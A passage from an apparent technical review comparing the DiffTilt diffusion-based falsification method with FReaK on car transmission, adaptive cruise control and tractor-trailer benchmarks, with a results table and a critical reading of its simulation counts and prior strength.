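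Khandait and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, the strongest tool in the 2025 competition, on the car with automatic transmission and a line of five cars. The next table gives successes in ten attempts, followed by the average number of simulations in successful attempts. DiffTilt started with 16 unguided samples and could run at most 46 simulations per attempt. Its simulation counts leave out the training runs.

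| Requirement | FReaK | DiffTilt, 500 training runs | DiffTilt, 4,000 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 10 / 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s, at low engine speed | 10 / 6.2 | 2 / 20.0 | 10 / 25.5 |
| First gear held for 2.5 s | 10 / 8.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Second gear held for 2.5 s | 10 / 1.3 | 10 / 6.7 | 10 / 3.5 |
| Third gear held for 2.5 s | 10 / 1.1 | 0 | 10 / 12.1 |
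| Fourth gear held for 2.5 s | 10 / 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Five cars, CC4 | 10 / 176.7 | 2 / 27.4 | 3 / 25.3 |
| Five cars, CC5 | 10 / 48.2 | 7 / 23.2 | 9 / 19.7 |
| Five cars, CCx | 10 / 110.5 | 6 / 22.1 | 10 / 18.1 |

Gear changes in jumps, so the robustness of the gear requirements is flat and the surrogate's gradient is close to zero. The reverse steps then follow only the prior, which amounts to random sampling. DiffTilt never found an input that violated the requirements for first and fourth gear.

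It did violate those for second and third gear with 4,000 training runs, which Khandait and colleagues take as a sign that flat robustness is not always a problem. The simulation counts suggest another explanation. The averages of 3.5 and 12.1 are below the 16 initial samples, so most of these violations must have turned up among those samples, before any tilting. For third gear, starting with 16 unguided samples instead of four also raised the number of successes from seven to ten.

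Guidance did help with some of the speed requirements. In the OGAN comparison, random sampling found a violation of the limit of 35 at low engine speed in half of its attempts of 300 runs each. At that rate, 46 random runs would succeed about 10 per cent of the time, whereas DiffTilt succeeded in nine of ten attempts. If the random signals were similar, about nine of the 4,000 training runs might already have violated the requirement, and checking them could have made the search unnecessary.

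For the line of cars, the number of simulations is small partly because of the limit, since no successful attempt could take more than 46. On CC4, DiffTilt failed in seven of ten attempts, so an engineer who restarted it until it succeeded would need about 133 simulations on average, not 25. DiffTilt has a real advantage on CCx, with 18 simulations compared with 110. But FReaK needed only about 348 simulations in total to violate all six requirements for this system, less than a tenth of DiffTilt's 4,000 training runs.

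DiffTilt did best on a new benchmark in which a tractor must manoeuvre its trailer to a target. The formal requirement is that the vehicle never reaches the target, so a "failure" is a successful manoeuvre. With 4,000 training runs, DiffTilt succeeded in all ten attempts in each of six settings, while FReaK did so only in the two parking settings and succeeded one to eight times in each of the others. But DiffTilt had a more informative objective, because its score measured progress towards the target throughout the run, while FReaK had only the formal requirement. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the diffusion model.

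None of these systems has a neural controller, and for the cars, closeness to the prior does not measure realism. The diffusion model was trained on randomly generated pedal signals, so a typical input may not resemble anything a driver would do. Training the prior on recorded driving would make closeness a more meaningful measure, but the strength of the tilt would still matter. Khandait and colleagues set $\beta$ to 20 for the transmission and 100 for the line of cars, with scores scaled to the spread of the robustness values. In the one-dimensional example, a tilt of 20 would move the average input 20 standard deviations from the centre. Real signals have fixed limits that prevent such a shift, but the prior still has little influence at this strength, much like the weak likelihood penalty on STRIVE's attackers. Khandait and colleagues warn that a large $\beta$ pushes samples into regions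 where the diffusion model is least accurate.
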